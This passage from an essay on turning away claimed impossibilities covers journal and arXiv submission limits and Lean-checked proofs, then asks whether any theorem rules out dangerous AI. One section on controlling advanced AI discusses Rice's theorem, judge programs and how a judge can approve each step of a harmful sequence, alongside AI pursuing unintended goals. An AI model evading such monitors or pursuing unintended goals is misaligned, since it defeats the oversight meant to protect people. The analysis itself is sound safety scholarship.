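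Theory of Computing's *For authors* limits authors to one paper in 36 months and requires them to hand over all earlier reviews. The journal explains that people kept resubmitting slightly corrected versions after referees had found the mistakes. Under the ACM's limit, Ancelot could have sent the Paris Academy only two of his ten memoirs.

The *Policies* of Logical Methods in Computer Science are stricter. They ask for an exceptionally clear paper, a cover letter that explains the new ideas, and prior discussion with experts in a public forum. If a paper falls short, the editors reject it without sending it to referees, and its authors can't submit another on the topic for a year. This moves much of the work to the author, as a request for a model does. A correct but badly written proof would also have to wait.

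These precautions make sense because a journal can accept a wrong proof. In 2025 *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a paper whose authors claimed a result even stronger than P ≠ NP. One of them was the journal's deputy editor-in-chief. Allender and Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist, found a gap in the proof and also had a quicker objection. For a puzzle with 100 unknowns that can each take 10 values, the paper's main theorem implied that a computer would need roughly 10⁹⁰ steps or more, but Williams had published a method twenty years earlier that needs roughly 10⁸⁰. Nicole's polygon tables had worked the same way. The editor-in-chief nevertheless declined to retract the paper.

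The website arXiv, where scientists post papers before or alongside formal publication, has used broader limits. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would consider review articles, which survey other people's research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had accepted them. According to the news site 404 Media, the section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and AI had made them easy to write. Nobody at arXiv suggested that review articles as a class were false. The rule leaves journals and conferences to examine the papers, so an author with something worthwhile to say can get in later, though an opinion about a current question may be out of date by then.

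In October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science on the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake uses up one of the author's submissions. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by having different members submit. According to *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025), some AI conferences that cap the number of papers per author reject the excess in order of identification number, regardless of quality.

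A workload rule is easier to defend than a standing refusal because a mistake usually delays the author's hearing instead of denying it. But the rule is not evidence about whether a paper is right. The Academy's complaint that quadratures took up its time would have justified a limit like the ACM's, but the Academy needed mathematical grounds to refuse people who had never written to it before.

### What computer-checked proofs change

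A proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, is now the mathematical equivalent of the working model. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof, which is about 17 million lines long, with the company's AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the next day that the proof establishes the hypothesis.

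Checking a file still takes some human work. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that someone must check that the code states the theorem the author claims to have proved. For example, a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that did not exclude zero would be false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Someone also has to compile the code, confirm that it proves the stated theorem, and check that it does not exploit a fault in Lean.

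For a famous problem, however, experts have to write the statement only once. The certifiers could compare Alpöge's result with a version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's library. A journal could do the same for P versus NP by publishing an official statement and running any file submitted as a proof or disproof. This check would almost certainly recognise a true proof, would very rarely accept a false one, and would take mostly computer time. Editors would then have much less reason to limit authors to one attempt every two years.

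A check in Lean would settle whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians want more than that from a paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that a Lean proof can differ from the written proof, so a successful check doesn't guarantee that the written argument is sound. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) compares believing a theorem because Lean accepts it to an appeal to authority. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a result becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of machine-made proofs uses up the attention they need to do so. A journal might therefore accept that a proof is correct and still decline to publish it.

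An academy that receives attempts to square the circle could now replace its ban with a standard reply asking for a computer-checkable proof, written in Lean, of an agreed statement. If a proof passed, there would be either a fault in the checker or a contradiction in mathematics itself, and either would be worth the academy's time. Patent offices can't do the same for perpetual motion, because checking a proof about an ideal machine wouldn't show whether the real one has a hidden battery.

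## Does any law or theorem rule out dangerous AI?

A physicist can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without seeing it because the laws of thermodynamics forbid exactly what its inventor claims. To dismiss warnings about AI with the same confidence, a skeptic would need a law or theorem that forbids exactly what the warnings describe.

### What the principle would have to forbid

A principle that ruled out dangerous AI would have to show that nobody can build an AI system capable of killing most people or permanently taking control away from them. Showing that a machine can't be conscious, think like a person, know everything or avoid all mistakes would not be enough, because a machine can be dangerous without doing any of these. It might not even need broad intelligence. The smallpox virus, which has no intelligence and a genome of about 186,000 letters, killed roughly 300 million people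 in the twentieth century. An AI that excelled at designing viruses and was useless at everything else could do enormous harm if somebody made them.

The principle would also have to be consistent with what people have done. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and consists of ordinary matter. Groups of people with such brains have built nuclear and biological weapons, so any law that matter cannot do this is false. Birds had already refuted the claim that nothing heavier than air can fly in a similar way, by being heavier than air and flying.

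Like the birds, though, the brain shows only what nature allows. It doesn't show that engineers can build an equivalent, or that they could do it with digital computers. A skeptic could accept this evidence and still argue that the brain does something no computer can do, or that the right program exists but nobody will ever find it.

### Physical limits on computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, so it is about as secure as the case against a perpetual motion machine of the second kind.

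Computers use far more energy than the physical minimum for erasing a bit. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, uses about 700 watts to do roughly a million billion simple calculations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each. Even if every calculation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use more than 200,000 times the minimum. The speed of light limits computers too, but brains obey the same physics and work with much slower signals. In a thousandth of a second, light travels 300 kilometres, while a fast nerve impulse travels about 10 centimetres.

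These limits do forbid solving hard problems by trying every possibility. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. Erasing a single bit for each would take about 10⁵⁵ times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime. No computer could examine all those games, but one beat the world chess champion in 1997 after examining only a tiny fraction of them, and people now lose to chess programs every day.

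### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. For each such set F, he constructed a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G, F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

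The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines. In his argument, a machine that does arithmetic follows some formal system F and cannot prove its own G, but a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and suggested that a future theory of quantum gravity would describe it.

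The weak step is "see that G is true". The person knows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent, which people often can't know. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his own axioms until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in 1902. A system that captured everything a human mathematician could ever prove would be much harder to check, and it might well be inconsistent, since people contradict themselves.

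Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their conclusion would give a skeptic little support. Some person could prove statements in arithmetic that a given machine could not, but that would not stop the machine from designing a virus. Unlike some rival arguments, theirs leaves room for human intelligence, but it rules out only a complete digital copy of a mathematician.

### Theorems about every possible problem

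The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, seem to limit machine learning more directly. According to these theorems, no method of learning or searching performs better than any other on average across all possible problems.

If the Sun either rises or doesn't on each of ten days, there are 1,024 possible records. After nine sunrises, only two are left, one with a tenth sunrise and one without. Someone who treats all the records as equally likely therefore has no reason to expect a tenth sunrise, and averaged over all the records, no forecasting rule does better than a coin toss.

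The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to human forecasters, who can still predict sunrises well. They succeed because the world is regular and their brains suit its regularities. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, makes the same point about machines. For any particular problem that a computer can solve, a good model exists. Engineers improve their chances of finding it by giving a system an "inductive bias", a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. For example, networks that recognise photographs have a structure that suits natural images.

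Results about computing time have a similar limitation. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Such a method would show that P equals NP, and most experts believe none exists. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that training can be NP-hard even for a tiny neural network with two hidden units and one output. The task is to decide whether any setting of the network fits a given list of examples perfectly. Yet companies now train networks with many billions of adjustable numbers. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that the result concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that every practical case is hard. Engineers also don't need a perfect fit.

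An impossibility theorem about a whole class of problems can still allow easy cases, as with trisecting angles. Such a theorem rules out a dangerous AI only if the AI would have to solve every problem in the class, or if someone shows that the problems it needs to solve are among the hard ones.

### The intractability proof of 2024

The most ambitious attempt to apply such a theorem to AI comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia has flawless examples of situations and what people did in them, and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle.

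The standard for success is very low. The program only has to do slightly better than random guessing at choosing something a person might do. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses to each situation were human-like, guessing would succeed 1 per cent of the time, and a program that managed 2 per cent might pass. Dr. Ingenia also needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, and promises that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than random guessing. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard.

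Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that worked. Someone could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it many times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. Whether the best program clearly beat the coin would show whether the labels were predictable. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is usually assumed, no such method exists. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which may look human but go wrong in an enormous number of situations.

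Guerzhoy found a gap between the informal account and the proof. The informal account takes its examples from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a fast program could generate, including one whose output is scrambled like a cipher. Human behaviour has much more structure than that. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn from every source, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is a source no method can learn from.

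To show the gap, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network did it well in 2012. The same substitution would show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that this behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers whether some part of human behaviour might qualify, such as people working through complicated procedures in their heads. But it is easy to choose a part that is hard to learn for uninteresting reasons. For example, neither a machine nor another person can predict what someone will write in a code based on a secret random key.

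A repaired theorem would also have to be consistent with the fact that children learn to behave like the people around them from a few years of examples. Evolution has given their brains an inductive bias that helps them do this, but the theorem is supposed to hold whatever method the engineer uses, including one that builds in such a bias.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is achievable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. The more basic problem for a skeptic is that the theorem is about resemblance to people. A system that could shut down a country's power stations would be just as dangerous even if a psychologist could easily tell it from a human being.

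### Can anyone model a complex system well enough?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025), Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes over time and behaves differently in different contexts. Mathematicians can model such systems only partially, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program will ever reproduce what these systems do.

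Landgrebe and Smith restated the argument in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which bases the formal part on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that, each round, multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average grows by 5 per cent a round, so players who start with $100 would have an average of about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a player with 50 wins and 50 losses would have 52 cents. A few very lucky players would hold nearly all the money, so anyone who knew only the average would badly misjudge their own likely result.

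Learning from data has a related weakness. A trained system has a statistical guarantee only if new cases come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this distribution never stays fixed in human life, so good results in training guarantee nothing about future performance.

That is right about guarantees, but people have none either. They too can learn only from the past, yet they often cope with new situations. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and call the ability to respond well without preparation "intelligence". They are also strict materialists, so they believe that a physical object can have this ability. They need a proof that a computer can't acquire it, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't provide one.

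Critics of Landgrebe and Smith often reply that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, since a brain is a physical system. They answer that this would require knowing the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around them. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but engineers can also train neural networks, which is more like breeding than like writing down the equations of a brain. Evolution produced brains without a model of anything, and farmers improved wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

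A trained network is still an imperfect kind of model, so it matters how good a model has to be. In a review of the book's argument, Simon (2023) points out that scientists can't find exact solutions even for three bodies attracting each other by gravity, and rely on approximations. Space agencies have nevertheless sent probes to Saturn. Simon calls it "extremely ambitious" to claim that no approximation of a fully complex system will ever be good enough. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, concludes that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and have not ruled out other kinds of theory.

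Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as a whole. This is a prediction about every future mathematician. It may turn out to be true, but it is an opinion, like the patent examiner's view of human flight, and much weaker than a proven result such as Lindemann's theorem. A dangerous machine would also need much less than a model of everything, just as a burglar can rob a house without understanding the town's economy.

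### Can a machine improve itself without new information?

Some people fear that AI systems will design better AI systems, which will design better ones still, until people can't keep up. One counterargument relies on a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Roughly, processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. If a photograph is too blurred to show a car's number plate, copying or sharpening it will not recover the number from the photograph alone.

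*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies this to a language model that writes its own training material. Let X stand for the ability the model is trying to acquire. In each round the model generates data and then trains on them. The data depend only on the old model and random noise, so

information about X in the new model ≤ information about X in the old model.

The loop adds no information, however many rounds follow. The theorem is sound, but it holds only while the loop stays closed. According to the paper itself, outside data or a check against the correct answer can add information.

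Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) also argue, in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, that there is no reason for a model trained only to reproduce its own output to improve, and that it may lose rare facts. They describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". They distinguish being autonomous from being cut off from the world, since a system can work without human help and still run experiments, read instruments or submit proofs to a checker.

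They also tested 26 language models on digit sequences produced by short programs. None came within the margin set for a good approximation to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours the short ones. But neither computers nor people can carry out that method exactly, so falling short of it is weak evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

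Information in this technical sense is also different from ability. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so working out that move adds no information. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules, and within hours of playing against itself it could beat the strongest chess programs then available. It had become much better at using the rules without gaining any information they did not contain. Zenil and colleagues similarly distinguish between the information that is available and the part that a system with limited resources can access.

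A mathematician can make progress alone in an empty room, so the theorem does not forbid a closed system from becoming more capable. Even if machines could not improve themselves, people could keep improving them, and that could still lead to a catastrophe.

### What the Riemann proof tests

Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, is a useful test of these arguments because there was no earlier proof to include in the training data.

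Landgrebe and Smith had good reasons to distrust some earlier evidence. They cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which made them look better than they were. The auditors examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which would have made models look worse. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis. But they also predict that models will be unable to cope with sequences of text absent from their training material.

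Their paper is dated 9 October 2026, six weeks before Alpöge released the proof. The prediction, at least in that general form, has turned out to be wrong. The proof is 17 million lines long and no one had written it before, so it wasn't in anyone's training material.

The proof also shows that the data-processing inequality has little bearing on ability. The Riemann hypothesis follows from axioms that mathematicians have used for a century, so proving it added no information in the technical sense, yet no one could do it until 2026. Lean also provides the kind of outside check that the inequality allows.

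Most of the theorems themselves are unaffected. Gödel showed that some statements have no proof in a given system, which is compatible with the Riemann hypothesis turning out to have one. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes further limits, including true statements whose shortest proofs are far too long for anyone to write down, and these are as hopeless to prove as before. A follower of Penrose could also argue that the human involved, Alpöge, supplied the understanding, although this becomes harder to maintain as the machine does more of the work.

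van Rooij and colleagues could say that the proof has nothing to do with their theorem, because no human being behaves like that. This is a fair defence of the theorem and a poor one for a skeptic. A "decoy" that proves the Riemann hypothesis may be a bad model of the human mind, but nobody could call it incapable.

Landgrebe and Smith have the best remaining reply. They distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", which explicit equations can describe. Mathematics has fixed rules and automatic checking, while running a company or a war has neither, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about AI in such settings. It is better evidence about tasks in which a machine can quickly check whether an attempt worked, such as breaking into a computer.

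### Is it impossible to control advanced AI?

Some of the people most worried about AI also appeal to impossibility. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws on perpetual motion to argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) cannot be controlled. He compares controlling it to building a "perpetual safety machine" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). *The Control Problem*, a forum post, also compares the problem to perpetual motion. Their being right would count against the skeptics, but their claim has to meet the same standard as other claims of impossibility.

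Such arguments most often use Rice's theorem. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem follows from Alan Turing's earlier proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

A perfect safety checker for programs is impossible. If someone had one, they could take any program, add a harmful action at the end, and use the checker to test whether the result is safe. The harmful action would happen if and only if the original program stops, so the test would show whether it stops, and no procedure can do that for every program. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence.

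Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), who take AI risk seriously, disagreed. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to verify. Alfonseca's group had assumed that a superintelligence might run any program as part of its work. The Cambridge researchers replied that its designers could limit which programs it runs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people don't pick programs at random.

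The mistake is to turn a result about all possible programs into a claim about the AI that somebody will build. The 2024 intractability proof makes much the same mistake when it turns a result about all possible sources of data into a claim about human behaviour.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can verify every AI, but show how to build some that meet a given standard. In one of their designs, a separate "judge" program checks every output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless standard reply. If the AI and the judge both always stop, the system will never produce an output that its judge rejects.

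The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and nobody knows how to write a judge that recognises every step towards a catastrophe. Systems that act repeatedly are even harder to make safe, because the judge can approve each action in a sequence that does harm as a whole. Checking every possible input beforehand is infeasible, since an input of just 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. Melo and colleagues refute the claim that safety is always unprovable, but they leave most of the practical problem unsolved.

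Researchers also disagree about how widely Rice's theorem applies. Fox (2024) disputes the position of Alfonseca's group, arguing in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem cannot in general settle whether one can decide if a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. Other papers still build on such results. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorems of Rice and Gödel, and *The Alignment Trap* (2025) lists five "pillars of impossibility", including the claim that engineers cannot find a safe system or check that they have one.

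Yampolskiy makes a broader case of his own in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. One with more sense pulls over to the side, and one that understands the passenger better drives to the next toilet. A fourth doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them. As the car gets better at looking after people, they have less say in what it does. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety, because humans in charge may give foolish or malicious orders and an AI in charge leaves them with no control.

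This tension exists with any powerful servant or institution, and people manage it with partial arrangements. A car, for example, can obey the passenger except when that would cause a crash. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* attempts something closer to a proof, inspired by Gödel. It begins with an AI that must follow every order literally, which could not follow the order "Disobey!" because obeying would mean disobeying. Nobody else could follow that order either, and an AI that ignored it would do no harm.

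The answer depends heavily on how safe AI has to be. Yampolskiy writes that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that this is not good enough when extinction is possible. In the interview he compares the task to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug, on the first try, and keeping it that way for a century or more. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of one within a century would be about 63 per cent. But if the risk began at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total risk would never reach 2 per cent. No theorem establishes whether safety can improve that quickly, which depends on engineering and institutions.

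Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has proved the control problem *can* be solved. That is true, but people usually show that something is possible by doing it, and the lack of a proof that the problem can be solved doesn't prove that it can't. He quotes a warning on this point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky wrote that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and that a single counterexample would refute it. He compared it, among other things, to saying that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine. He admitted that when he called something impossible himself, he had usually meant only that he couldn't see how to do it.

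### Possible does not mean likely

A skeptic can accept that no known law forbids dangerous AI and still think it very improbable. Physics also allows a fair coin to land heads 100 times in a row, and it allows a tower ten kilometres high, which nobody has wanted to pay for. The brain and the Riemann proof make some kinds of machine more believable, but neither shows how likely such a machine would be to cause a catastrophe.

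Skeptics can't cite a law that nobody has found, though someone may yet discover a limit that nobody suspects. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century before Carnot found the limit on their efficiency. The academicians of 1775 had no proof that squaring the circle was impossible either, but nearly every mathematician in Europe agreed with them that it was. AI researchers have never come close to agreeing that a catastrophe is impossible.

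## What can AI risk skeptics justify without such a principle?

Few AI risk skeptics say that a catastrophe is impossible. Most say that it gets more attention than it deserves, because it is too improbable or the arguments for it are too weak.

### Thorstad on explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more intelligent than people. I. J. Good, the statistician who proved the theorem about free evidence, described such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed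 to follow.

He argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that there are several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but each doubling took about eighteen times as much research by 2014 as it had in 1971. Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If AI could do nine-tenths of a job instantly and nothing could speed up the rest, the job would get done only ten times faster. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms, and exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

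Thorstad thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not met the burden of proof that these arguments place on them. He says the arguments do not show that an explosion is physically impossible.

His point that ideas get harder to find is weaker than it looks, because AI could also supply more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, doubling their ability doubles the speed of the work, and each doubling takes 50 per cent more research than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven months, and an endless series of doublings would take only four years in total. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, growth would slow.

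*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general rule that growth in rounds reaches infinity in a finite time if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. If rounds cannot get shorter, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain in each round. A bottleneck that made every doubling take at least three months would therefore rule out a singularity. But in the example above, ability would still grow a thousandfold in about 4.3 years, compared with 3.8 without it.

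So the dispute depends on measurements of how quickly research gets harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the evidence as mixed but suggests that the returns to software research could plausibly be high enough for explosive growth. The chess ratings don't settle the dispute either, because every 400 points on the usual scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

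Thorstad's case is stronger against arguments for AI risk that don't assume an intelligence explosion. If powerful AI arrives slowly, rivals and governments have time to react. If it has ordinary abilities such as hacking and raising money, someone has to explain how these would cause extinction, when even using every nuclear weapon probably would not. And if the danger is distant, work done now may not suit the machines that are eventually built. It is fair to ask for a better argument on these grounds, but they don't show that no one can provide one.

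### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the world, but over decades. They set out this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

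Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a machine can do from what it changes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals, courts and companies will also change slowly, they argue, and an AI system will have to prove reliable on smaller decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* similarly said that having the best model on a laboratory's server isn't enough, because armies and companies still have to put it to use.

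This is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly cure most diseases or replace most workers. It is less reassuring about attacks, because attackers can use AI without waiting for their victims to adopt it. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a limit of this kind. In July, Narayanan told a conference that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI starts to improve itself (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He took that possibility seriously but was not especially worried about it, and said, "We're not AI skeptics." In October, he argued on The Ezra Klein Show that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutions for people to learn from them (*Intelligence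 Isn't Power*, 2026).

In November the two men and a colleague founded a research organisation to study such questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put measuring progress towards self-improving AI first on their research agenda. They also want society to be able to withstand harmful uses of AI even when efforts to make the models safe fail. They would have no reason to do this work if they thought the danger did not deserve serious attention. Their position supports preparing differently, and perhaps more calmly, but not refusing to examine the danger.

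### The record of failed predictions

Many skeptics point out that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that if the world's population kept growing as it had, it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million in that decade.

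Predictions about AI have failed too. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

Dates that forecasters get by extending a curve deserve particular suspicion. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* lists estimates for a singularity ranging from von Foerster's 2026 to 2052, give or take ten years. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes that the statistical error makes it almost impossible to calculate a reliable date, and mentions one estimate that put a singularity in economic growth in 2005.

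Some critics treat the idea of AI risk as religion in disguise. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports the mocking phrase "rapture of the nerds". The resemblance to religion may help explain why the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't affect whether a machine could design a virus.

The record is also biased. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to note it, so every such prediction on record has to be a failure. Other predictions of disaster fail because people act on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out.

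Even at face value, the record of failed predictions of doom doesn't justify much confidence in dismissing the next one. By Laplace's rule, after a hundred failures the next prediction would still have a 1 in 102 chance of coming true. A skeptic can fairly reply that such predictions are easy to make, and that counting all of them would make the figure much lower. But the figure then depends on whose predictions are counted, and a street preacher's failed prediction is weak evidence about an engineer's warning.

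### What the Academy's example can support

Skeptics can make a better argument from the Paris Academy's decision in 1775 to stop examining papers on circle-squaring and perpetual motion. The Academy had no proof of impossibility either. It had informed opinion, ninety years of bad papers and too little time, and it turned out to be right. A skeptic might say that if its decision was reasonable, people can ignore the next essay about AI and extinction without waiting for a theorem.

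The comparison works only if the arguments about AI resemble the quadratures, and they differ in how their conclusions can be checked. Nicole's tables could expose a false quadrature whatever its reasoning, but no such table exists for AI outcomes. Thorstad can show that a premise lacks support, but he has no independent way to check whether the conclusion is false.

The quadratures also all claimed to do one thing with the same two tools. Arguments for AI risk share a conclusion but reach it for different reasons. One is about machines that improve themselves, and another is about machines that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Others are about people who use AI to make a weapon or seize power, or who hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back. Disproving the argument about self-improvement would not reduce the danger from an AI-designed virus.

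Some skeptics find this variety of arguments suspicious. The reading list *against doom and pause ai* recommends an essay that criticises "undefeatable" arguments for doom, and endorses its claim that having many arguments is no merit. That is true if supporters produce a new argument whenever an old one fails and never lower their estimate. But the failure of several arguments doesn't show that the others are unsound, so someone still has to examine each kind.

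The best candidate for a shared flaw comes from a 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. Thorstad discussed the claim that if humanity survives the arrival of AI, very intelligent machines will protect it from nearly everything else. He said that people who make this claim while saying they don't assume a singularity still rely on one, because they have no other explanation for how machines would gain such powers. A skeptic could extend this objection to arguments in which AI simply outwits everyone, and it would be a good one. It doesn't apply to arguments that require only abilities people already have.

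Scholars have also examined far fewer arguments for AI risk than the Academy examined quadratures. Clairaut and his colleagues had refuted dozens of quadratures before they stopped examining them. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that when he wanted to respond to an argument for AI risk around 2021, he found only one with enough backing to merit a reply. He has since written about others.

Experience without a proof can also mislead, as it did when the Academy's commissioners decided that the stone at Lucé had not fallen from the sky. A skeptic can safely follow the Academy's treatment of Ancelot, who had sent ten memoirs with the same mistake, and decline to read new versions of an argument after answering the earlier ones.

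### Would a refusal be fair?

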